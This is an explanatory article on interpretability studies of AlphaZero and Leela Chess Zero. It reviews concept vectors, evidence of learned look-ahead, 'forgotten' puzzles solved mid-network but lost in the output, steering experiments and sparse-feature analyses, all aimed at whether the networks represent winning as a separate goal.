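Schut and colleagues report that White stands better at the end of this line because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. With the pawn on h7, White would be lost. The two final positions contain the same pieces, so distinguishing the good sacrifice from the bad one requires more than a material count, however weighted; including the shelter around the king would be enough. The example therefore rules out an evaluator that only counts material, but not a detailed one that adds up rules of thumb.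 It also comes from the search, and the article does not give the network's own evaluation of the two positions.

The second puzzle for the same concept involves White's own king, which stands on b1. AlphaZero starts with a quiet queen move. Five moves later, in one variation, it advances the b-pawn in front of the king and lets Black's queen capture the pawn with check. White then sacrifices a knight and comes out ahead. The pawn advance gives up material and king safety in return for space and open lines for White's pieces. The grandmaster who commented on the plan called the advance "not natural".

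To relate such concepts to familiar ones, Schut and colleagues drew graphs in which the edge between two concepts depends on how strongly their vectors are related and how often the concepts occur together. The concept behind these two puzzles has a positive edge to White's space and a negative edge from it. The researchers interpret this as a plan to gain space, which is easier when a player has little to begin with. Positive edges also connect the concept with recapturing, which fits a temporary loss of material. In the preprint's graph for another concept, shown with a position in which one side is a pawn down, the edge to king safety is negative.

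The graphs fit the moves, but the researchers chose the explanations after seeing both. An edge shows that concepts are associated in these positions, but not how much king safety AlphaZero would give up for a given amount of space, which is needed to support a claim about trade-offs.

AlphaZero sometimes moves its pieces away from the enemy king. In one example, Black's king is weak and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe this as the only plan that keeps the advantage, although it relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time. This example and the two puzzles make it unlikely that the full system follows a fixed ranking with material, attack or king safety first.

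### Is the result the final goal of every plan?

Schut and colleagues assume that the "terminal goal" of a plan, the goal an agent pursues for its own sake, is to maximise the outcome in every position. Within a particular position, they also expect instrumental goals that serve the terminal one, such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board. They expect similar positions to call for similar instrumental goals, and the concept vectors are meant to capture these goals.

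The assumption holds for the full system because of how the search is designed, but an experiment would have to show that it holds for the network alone.

The evidence does not test whether winning is a separate part of AlphaZero's evaluation, because the method takes the search's ranking of lines as given and would work with any other ranking. A program trained to control as many squares as possible by move 60, whatever the result of the game, would also rank some lines above others, and the same inequalities would yield concept vectors. Some of those vectors would probably represent pawn sacrifices that open the board. Earlier checkpoints could learn them, and perhaps grandmasters could too. The graphs might again link the sacrifices to space, but space would be this program's terminal goal and winning at most a side effect.

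AlphaZero's sacrifices are evidence that material is not its terminal goal, since it gives up a queen without regaining its full value within the line. Space is harder to rule out because, in both puzzles with the queen and the b-pawn, AlphaZero ends up with more activity and a better position, so pursuing space and pursuing a win would lead to the same moves.

Schut and colleagues' data could help show whether AlphaZero values a concept such as space for itself or only as a means to winning. To find prototypes, they ran the search on many positions and kept those where the preferred line had the higher concept score. The positions they set aside include some where AlphaZero chose a line with a lower concept score than one it rejected. If it reliably gives up space whenever space and the expected result conflict, space is instrumental, at least for the full system. Repeating the comparison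 with the policy head's first choice, without search, would show whether the network alone also gives up space in these positions.

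## When Leela Chess Zero finds a win and plays something safer

To learn whether a network gives up a concept such as space or king safety when winning requires it, researchers need positions where the concept conflicts with winning and a way to follow the choice inside the network. Nobody outside DeepMind can do this with AlphaZero, but several researchers have done it with Leela Chess Zero (Leela). In thousands of chess puzzles, they found that the policy head ranks the winning move first when read partway through Leela's network, but the final output ranks a safer, worse move first.

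### Leela's transformer

The network in these studies is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has about 100 million parameters and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares. For each of the 4,096 (64 × 64) pairs of squares, a head assigns a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other. A feed-forward step then recalculates the numbers representing each square separately.

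| | AlphaZero's network | Leela's transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 residual blocks | 15 layers |
| Activations per square | 256 | 768 |
| Squares that one layer can draw on | Nearby squares | The whole board |
| Value output | One number from −1 to 1 | Probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss |
| Additional output | None | Number of moves left in the game |
| Training games | Its own self-play | Self-play by an earlier Leela network |

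Leela's policy and value heads learned from the same kinds of target as AlphaZero's. Findings about what networks learn from these targets are therefore more likely to apply to AlphaZero than findings about particular layers in Leela.

Leela's policy head scores each move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) took this as a hint that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

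### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 tactical puzzles from Lichess that Leela's network solves without search but a smaller Leela network does not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook mates on h4. The researchers count moves by both sides, so the rook's move is the third.

They used activation patching to test which squares matter. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela no longer favoured the solution. They kept only alterations that hardly affected the smaller network, to exclude differences that a simple rule of thumb would detect. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If this made Leela less likely to choose the solution, that square held information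 the network needed.

The researchers measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the solution's probability. In layer 10, patching the square that the third move reaches lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

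One attention head, L12H12, often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight for this copying to zero, the solution's log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Other heads have weights that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from copying information out of the third move's destination. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, which suggests that the network uses these heads to compute what the piece would do from its new square.

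A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random parameters.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines. Patching the fifth move's destination also affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move better than probes on a random network did, although their accuracy was low. L12H12 copied information back from later moves when the moves formed a similar pattern of squares, so it does not seem tied to one look-ahead depth.

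Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This shows that the network represents the continuations of both lines, but it is weak evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the other's probability. L12H12 also handled the two lines independently.

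The same head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another, L12H17, matters more in lines that do not. A general notion of winning would have to cover both kinds of line. But these heads carry information about moves, and the network could still use both to form a single estimate of the result.

Cruz acknowledges that the tests cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The tests also do not show what standard the network uses to evaluate the lines it represents. To study that standard, researchers need cases where the network represents a winning line and then plays a different move.

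### Reading the choice of move at every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for such cases in the same network. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's output head to the activations of an earlier layer. To read layer 10, for example, they zeroed everything that the attention and feed-forward steps of layers 11 to 14 would add. They kept the later rescaling steps, which the policy head relies on, and let the policy head rank the moves as usual.

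The resulting rankings are good enough to play chess with. In a tournament between the layers, in which each always played its first choice, strength rose with depth:

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the network's output) | 2,268 |

The ranking of the moves bears little relation to the final ranking until the last few layers, while the probabilities are about equally concentrated in every layer. The late layers therefore reorder the moves rather than strengthen an existing ranking.

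Training adjusted the layers only for their combined effect on the output, and each layer adds to what earlier ones produced. A move can therefore rank first at a middle layer and lower at the end, just as a running total can be positive halfway through a sum and negative when it is finished. This change in ranking does not by itself show that the network computed the solution and then overrode it. To show that a middle layer has solved a puzzle, researchers need evidence of how the move came to rank first there.

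### The forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They started from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. A weaker network had to give the solution a probability below 5%, and Leela had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves.

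Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the line. The first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, but in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two.

In one mate in two, Black first captures on f1 with the queen, giving check. The last column shows the value head's probability of a Black win in the position after the move.

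| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output | Win after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 | 45.7% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| Queen to c8 | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Queen to d7 | <0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.2% |

The two quiet queen moves are safe only in that they risk no material immediately. Black is losing badly without the mate, and is still losing after either move. In another puzzle, a rook sacrifice wins the queen. The sacrifice's probability peaks at 82.7% in layer 10 but falls to 31.6% in the output, where a king move ranks first. The value head estimates a 91% chance that the player loses after that king move.

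The early figures for the capture on f1 also show why a correct move in the middle of the network may not come from calculation. After layer 0, four queen captures, including the one on f1, share 98% of the probability. The early layers favour captures in general, and most solutions to these puzzles are captures, so some solutions will rank first in those layers without any look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's destination also had an unusually large effect in these puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present when this effect was larger than that of 95% of patches to random squares, and 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could use met this criterion. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

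The researchers ran a stricter test of whether the correct move's lead depends on look-ahead. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Setting the one relevant weight in L12H12 to zero removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. Also zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head raised this to 44.4%. Zeroing each head's strongest other weight instead gave 7.5%.

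These figures are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. They show that look-ahead supports the correct move in a substantial share of forgotten puzzles. In the rest, a preference for checks and captures may have been enough to favor the correct move.

The correct move ranks first after layer 13 in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The share rises to 63.4% after layer 14's attention step, then falls to zero, by definition, after its feed-forward step. In most of these puzzles, the correct move therefore drops from first place during the last calculation before the output heads.

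Overall, the last layer helps the network win more often than it hurts. Adding it raises the network's rating by about 600 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 97% against the version without it. Layer 13 gets the first move right in 76.7% of the solved puzzles, so the last layer moves the solution into first place in the remaining 5,500 or so. It moves the solution out of first place in about 3,800 forgotten puzzles.

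### From attack towards safety

To describe what the late layers add, Sandmann and colleagues measured which concepts each layer's ranking favours. They used Stockfish 8's terms, as McGrath and colleagues had, but applied them to the moves rather than to the activations. For a concept c, the preference of layer ℓ in position s is

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, s′ is the position after that move, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The result is the average change in the concept if someone chose moves at random with the layer's probabilities.

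Suppose a position has three legal moves, which change the player's king safety by −40, 0 and +20 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A middle layer gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its preference for king safety is −24 + 0 + 2 = −22. If the output gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the preference is −4 + 0 + 10 = +6.

The researchers averaged this measure over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

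The shift appears in ordinary positions as well as in puzzles, so it is a general feature of how the network chooses moves. It also coincides with the sharp rise in playing strength. Weak players often attack without enough support, and a network that corrects this habit would show the same shift. The measure does not show whether the late layers favour safety itself or favour safer moves because they are better on average.

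It also has the usual weakness of Stockfish's terms, which the researchers use as stand-ins for whatever the network represents. The terms look only one move ahead, so they score a sacrifice before the player gains anything in return. The researchers themselves chose to group threats and king safety as safety concepts.

### Steering against safety

To test whether this preference causes the failures, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network. They calculated how small changes to a layer's activations would affect the output's preference for a concept and averaged the result over 10,000 ordinary positions. This gave one direction, v, of 768 numbers. They then changed the activations h of every square to

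h′ = h + α · N · v

where v has length 1, N is the average length of the activation vectors in that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α makes the network give the concept less weight. With α = −0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector, which is a large change.

The researchers tested this on 10,000 general Lichess puzzles, of which the network normally solves 88.6%. They chose the strength, α, on a random half of the puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this for 200 splits. Reducing the weight of the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, raising the solve rate to 92.4%. With α fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

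The same setting, chosen without using the forgotten puzzles, recovered 71.7% of the 8,595 that do not overlap with the general set.

A large disturbance in any direction might change many wrong answers, so Sandmann and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions on the general puzzles. Directions for the safety concepts did substantially better than the random ones. When they selected the best of all Stockfish's terms for each split, it was a safety concept every time.

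Another concern is that steering might only make captures and checks more attractive. Concepts that mark such moves more clearly tended to steer better, but the relationship was only moderate. The opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the exposure of the opponent's king all improved results more than this relationship predicts. The player's own king safety did not clearly exceed the prediction, and it helped only in the last few layers. There is therefore better evidence that the network has a habit of avoiding danger from threats than that it has a habit of protecting its king.

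The 71.7% should be compared with a baseline above zero, because reading the moves after layer 13, without any steering, already gives the correct first move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. By definition, the last layer's output is wrong in these puzzles, so almost anything that weakens that layer's influence will recover some of them. The researchers used random directions as a control for the general puzzles, but they give no such control for the 71.7%.

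The steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Together with the total of 519, these percentages imply that roughly 240 of the newly solved puzzles had no earlier solution to restore. In those cases, a stronger preference for attack must have produced a new first choice. That preference helps with puzzles because they tend to be positions with a single forcing win, whether they are composed or, as on Lichess, selected from real games.

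Steering early in the network works almost as well. Increasing the weight of the opponent's king exposure at layer 2 raised the solve rate to 92.1%, with 186 puzzles lost. In the forgotten puzzles this recovered, about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer. The early change seems to work mainly by weakening the final layer's effect, which supports the researchers' account of where the problem is.

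### What the value head registers

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after the move the network selected. At first sight, the network seems to detect the win but not play for it.

But the comparison requires a separate pass for each position, with the move already on the board. When the network chooses a move, it sees only the puzzle position, and there the value head does not register a win either:

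| | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

On the same input, the two heads therefore agree. Sandmann and colleagues checked this with the Bellman equation, which says that a position's value should equal the average value of the positions that follow it, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each one:

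V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s′)

In the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a win probability of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which has an average probability of 16.9%. The value head's estimate is about right for a player who chooses moves with the policy head's probabilities.

However, the value head learned from games in which a search chose the moves. A search nearly always finds these solutions, so 21.6% is much too low a forecast for such games. The value head and the policy head are therefore wrong about the same positions. This is unsurprising because both take their input from the last layer, where most of the solutions disappear.

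No experiment has shown that the network's own estimate of the result was high when it chose the quiet move, which weakens the case that the policy head ignores that estimate. Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to read the policy head at each layer. Reading the value head the same way would show whether its estimate of a win also rises in the middle layers and falls at the end.

### What training would have asked for

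The network could also be playing quiet moves because it correctly learned a poor objective. Its policy head learned to match a search, and that search may have preferred quiet moves in these positions.

To rule this out, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on each puzzle with the original settings. In the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the solution 93.1% of its visits on average, and the solution was the most visited move in 99.4% of them. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have favored the winning move.

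The researchers think such positions most likely never occurred in training. They think the network learned from positions where safe play usually worked, and applies that lesson where safe play fails. Safe play would then resemble the green arrow in Hubinger's maze example.

The researchers also report that, in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the ranking after layer 13 is closer to the training target than the final ranking is. This is partly because forgotten puzzles are, by definition, ones that the final ranking gets wrong. In the solved puzzles, layer 13 is closer in only 7.3%.

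### How search recovers the win

The full engine plays the correct move in nearly all forgotten puzzles if its search is long enough. Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal engine with one whose policy head reads layer 13, keeping the value head the same in both.

| Positions searched | Normal engine | Engine with moves read from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
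| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search can find the winning move because it evaluates the position after each move, and the value head usually rates the position after the winning move as a win. The policy head's low probability for that move only delays the discovery, because the policy head's influence shrinks as the search grows.

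The habit of safe play therefore takes extra computation, and sometimes leads to worse results when time is short. In solved puzzles, however, the last layer reduces computation, since the normal engine needs one position while the engine that reads layer 13 needs 32 to reach 99.6%. When the search fails to find a solution even with the training settings, it is usually because the value head rates the position after the correct move as lost.

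### Habit or mistaken forecast

The steering experiment supports the view that habits of safe play drive Leela's choice of move. Reducing the weight of the opponent's threats changes the chosen move in the predicted direction, more effectively than random changes do. This does not show that the expected result plays no part in the choice.

The habit could be part of how the network estimates the result, so the second half does not follow. Suppose a move's score is the strength of its look-ahead signal, minus 0.6 for each threat the opponent has afterwards. A winning sacrifice with a signal of 1 that allows three threats scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. A quiet move with no signal that allows one threat scores −0.6, so it ranks higher. If steering lowers the weight of each threat to 0.4, the sacrifice scores −0.2 and the quiet move −0.4, so the sacrifice ranks higher.

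The score could be a tally of things the network favours for their own sake, as in the adder described earlier. It could equally be a badly calibrated forecast of the result that gives too much weight to threats. Steering has the same effect in either case unless the experimenter can hold an internal estimate of the result fixed.

The value head evidence fits the forecaster slightly better, because the network misjudges the result in the same positions where it chooses the wrong move. But two output heads that use the same faulty features would also fail together, even without a shared estimate of the result.

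The forgotten puzzles are evidence against one strong version of a separate goal, in which winning always takes priority. A program using Shannon's formula never gives up a calculated mate for better pawns, but Leela's network doesn't give mate that priority. In the forgotten mates in two, the third move is checkmate, and the network often holds information about that move and uses it. This adds so little support for the first move, however, that a preference against danger outweighs it.

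Someone who thinks the network has a separate goal of winning can reply that it may represent the mating move without representing that the move is mate. Predicting that a rook will go to a certain square is easier than confirming that the king has no escape. The probes and patching experiments show that the network contains information about the move, but not that the network identifies it as a win. If the network does not, a goal of winning could not make it favour the move for being mate.

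These failures don't show how often the network errs in ordinary games, because puzzles are unusual positions and the filters selected those in which a weaker network gives the solution a low probability. Even among general puzzles, the network solves almost nine in ten, many through sacrifices. The tendency that makes it fail 8,648 puzzles may also win it a much larger number of ordinary games.

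Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but they ran the look-ahead and steering experiments on only one. They have no precise account of how that network implements the preference for safety. Extending the result to AlphaZero requires a further inference, because its network has a different architecture and nobody has published a reading of its policy head at each block. AlphaZero's late blocks do hold information about mate threats, but the forgotten puzzles show that a network can hold information about a mating line and still choose another move.

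## Internal features that signal a winning position

The forgotten puzzles do not show whether Leela's network represents a mating move as a win or only as a likely next move. A probe for winning could not settle this, because it tests only for a concept that researchers have chosen in advance, and it may rely on material and king safety. Some researchers therefore split the activations into parts without choosing any concepts first, then examine what each part responds to. In one of Leela's networks, two of these parts respond to the expected result of the game.

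### Splitting activations into sparse features

The basic tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions usually far outnumber the activations, but in any one position nearly all the f's are zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few directions, and it needs no labels. Researchers call the directions features. To interpret a feature, they look for what the positions where it is most active have in common.

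Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied two variants of this method to Leela. The first is a transcoder, which imitates a feed-forward step. It takes the step's input x for one square and predicts the output ŷ:

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The first line computes a number for each of 16,384 features and sets all but the 30 largest to zero. The second multiplies the output direction of each of the 30 remaining features by its number and adds up the results. A feature therefore consists of a pattern that activates it and a direction it adds to the square's activations.

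Attention needs a different replacement because it moves information between squares. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced one called Lorsa, which replaces a layer's attention heads with a much larger number of simple ones. Each simple head takes a single number from every square and writes a single direction. Its activation on square i is

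zᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the number from square j and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. Suppose a head on h7 gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to d3, g6 and f7, whose numbers are 2, 0.5 and 0. Its activation is 1.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.5, and nearly all of it comes from d3. Attention weights alone would not show this, since a square can have a large weight and contribute nothing.

### What the features respond to

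Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and 1,024 activations per square. It is larger than the network in the forgotten-puzzle experiments. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles from Lichess.

The researchers trained a transcoder and a Lorsa module for every layer on 800 million squares (12.5 million positions) from human games on Lichess, and kept another 100 million squares for analysis. Each module explains more than 60% of the variance in the output it approximates, and the attention modules in the middle layers explain the least. An interpretation based on the features can miss whatever the modules fail to capture.

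Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responds to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons (single activations inside the feed-forward step). The players also rated the features as more complex than the neurons, so simplicity does not explain the features' consistency.

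Lin and colleagues sorted examples into seven categories: piece detection, source and target squares of the predicted move, value, captures, tactics, spatial relations and piece movement. They wrote a rule for each example and measured its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active.

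| Feature | Layer | Rule for an active square | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | Holds an opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| Queen exchange | 5 | Queens can be exchanged there | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Pawn capture | 6 | A pawn can capture a piece there | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Checkmate target | 13 | Own queen or rook can give check there | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Target square | 14 | The predicted move ends there | 99.2% | 78.7% |
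| High value | 14 | Any square, if the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low value | 14 | Any square, if the predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

The researchers chose these examples because they could interpret them, so the table does not show what share of all features is interpretable. Low recall can mean that several features each cover part of what a person would call one concept.

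### Features for won and lost positions

The high-value and low-value features are unusual because they mark no particular piece or move. Both are in the last layer, and their rule covers the whole board.

A feature that represents winning in general should be active in won positions of every kind. The high-value feature is active on fewer than half the squares in positions valued above 0.8, so it may respond only to some kinds of win, with other features covering the rest. Lin and colleagues did not compare different kinds of win, such as mating attacks and endgames a pawn up. The low-value feature has much higher recall, so it is a better candidate for a general signal of losing than the high-value feature is for a general signal of winning.

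The rule checks also do not separate winning from its usual causes. In most human games with a value above 0.8, the winning side is well ahead in material, so a feature that detected only a large material lead would often satisfy the same rule.

The network could represent winning and losing as a single quantity even though there are two features. The transcoder keeps only the largest activations, so a quantity running from −1 to 1 would need one feature for its high end and another for its low end.

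### A notion of winning or an early value output

Only the output heads follow layer 14, so the two features may simply be the value output forming one step early. Their spread across the board fits this explanation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related family of networks whose value head averages the activations of all 64 squares before it forecasts a win, draw or loss. Writing the same signal on every square is an effective way to pass an estimate to such a head. BT4's value head may combine the squares differently.

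Still, the features show that Leela's shared layers contain a signal of the expected result, or of something closely correlated with it, that the policy head could use. The AlphaZero experiments did not show this for AlphaZero, which probably computes the expected result largely inside its value head. Leela's high-value feature depends on a weighted sum of the input to the last feed-forward step, before the heads branch off, and Lin and colleagues trained the transcoder to imitate that step, not to predict the value.

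The arithmetic of the policy head shows what such a signal could do. In Monroe and colleagues' version, a move from square s to square t gets a score proportional to q_s · k_t, where q_s and k_t are lists of numbers computed from the two squares. A feature that adds the same direction to every square changes every q by some amount a and every k by some amount b:

(q_s + a) · (k_t + b) = q_s · k_t + q_s · b + a · k_t + a · b

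The last term is the same for every move, so it cancels when the head turns scores into probabilities. The two middle terms differ between moves, so a board-wide feature can affect the choice of move. For example, if two moves score 1.0 and 0.8, and the middle terms add 0.1 and 0.4, the new scores are 1.1 and 1.2 and the order reverses.

The high-value feature cannot fully replace the forecaster described earlier, which estimates the result after each possible move, because the feature describes the present position and is the same for every candidate move. It might lead the network to exchange pieces when ahead or complicate the game when behind, but finding the one winning move also requires information about that move.

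Lin and colleagues report no test of whether the two value features affect move choice. They could have tested this as they did for many other features, by altering them and measuring the effect on move probabilities.

Poupart's earlier work on Leela came closer to looking for an estimate specific to each continuation. The contrastive autoencoder in that study divides its features into a common group, c, and a differentiating group, d. For a position from a good line (+) and one from a bad line (−), training penalises

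|c⁺ − c⁻| + |d⁺ × d⁻|

The first part pushes the common features to be equal in both positions, and the second pushes each differentiating feature to be active in at most one. A feature for "this line is winning" would fit well among the differentiating features. But a probe that used only those features to tell good lines from bad had an F1 score of 0.566, barely above the 0.537 for the common features. The features that Poupart illustrates, for piece protection and rook threats, are hand-picked. The low score does not show that Leela lacks an estimate of the game's outcome, because a player who is a rook ahead may be winning in both lines.

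### A mate in one that gets 28.8%

Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White's queen on h3 can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, because a bishop on d3 supports the queen and Black's rook on f7 does not defend the pawn. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 with check and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

The probability the network gives the capture depends on the facts that make it mate. Three Lorsa features in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection lowered the mating move's probability to 23.4%, and subtracting twice the features' normal contribution lowered it to 0.7%. Copying a feature for the rook's defensive coverage onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, lowered the probability to 9.3%.

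In this last test, the checkmate-target feature's activation on h7 fell by 31.5%. Its rule in the table tests only for check, and a queen capture on h7 would still be check if the rook defended the pawn, so the feature seems to depend partly on whether the capture would succeed. It is a better candidate than the high-value feature for carrying information about winning with a particular move. But it covers only one way to win, and its activation should have fallen much further if it cleanly marked mate.

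The cause of the network's hesitation turned out to be White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. Removing the pawn from the board, or only the feature that detects it, had almost the same effect:

| Move | Original | Without the pawn | Without its feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

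Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive needs. In their account, the g2 pawn protects the queen and makes White's position look stable, which favours cautious play over an immediate win. As evidence, they found that removing the pawn feature reduced a later queen-exchange feature by 37%. They interpret this to mean that, without the pawn feature, the network evaluates the queen as unprotected and therefore favours moving it.

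The evidence for this chain of causes is thin. Steering directly against the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, about a twentieth of the full effect in log odds. The explanation also implies that removing the pawn feature should make both queen moves more likely, but the probability of the capture on d7 fell almost to zero.

Alternatively, all three moves may win in the original position, but without the g2 pawn White's king may be too exposed for the slower ones to work. Lin and colleagues give no values for the positions after the other two moves, so this remains possible. If so, the case is weak evidence about caution, because training does not reward quick wins.

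The researchers also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two most probable moves in many positions. On average, 7.05% of the distinct features in the two sets were shared, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of 100. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the average was 1.63%, or about three. Leela therefore seems to assess each move largely separately. It could still apply a common standard of winning by estimating the result for each move, but these measurements give no sign of one central estimate that drives all the moves.

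### Two meanings of "entangled"

Researchers usually decompose a network into sparse features because of the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, an idea Cammarata had helped to propose. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. On this view, most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one and added related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". A preliminary audit of the language model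 Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports another objection: neurons may together do something that nobody could infer from each one separately.

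Cammarata's evidence comes from image and language models. In Leela, the three players found the neurons much less consistent than the sparse features, which favours decomposition, although better tools might make the neurons easier to interpret. But *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams reported different results after decomposing the same AI model. Another decomposition of BT4 might therefore divide the two value features differently.

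None of this settles whether an evaluation is entangled in the sense that matters here, with no part that represents the goal alone. Suppose two neurons store an estimate of the result, r, and a material score, m, as

n₁ = r + m and n₂ = r − m

Both neurons mix the result with material, but r is half their sum and m is half their difference. An experimenter can change r to −r without changing m. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this arrangement as one way that neurons can have several meanings without superposition, because the directions are perpendicular but do not line up with single neurons.

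In true superposition, the same two neurons also have to represent a third quantity. If n₁ also includes a king-safety score k, half the sum becomes r + k/2, and an edit aimed at r disturbs king safety whenever k is not zero. The goal would still be present, but harder to change on its own. By contrast, the adder described earlier could have a separate neuron for each chess concept and none for the result. If Cammarata is right, researchers will find it easier to look for a separate goal, but the network may not contain one.

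### The missing experiment

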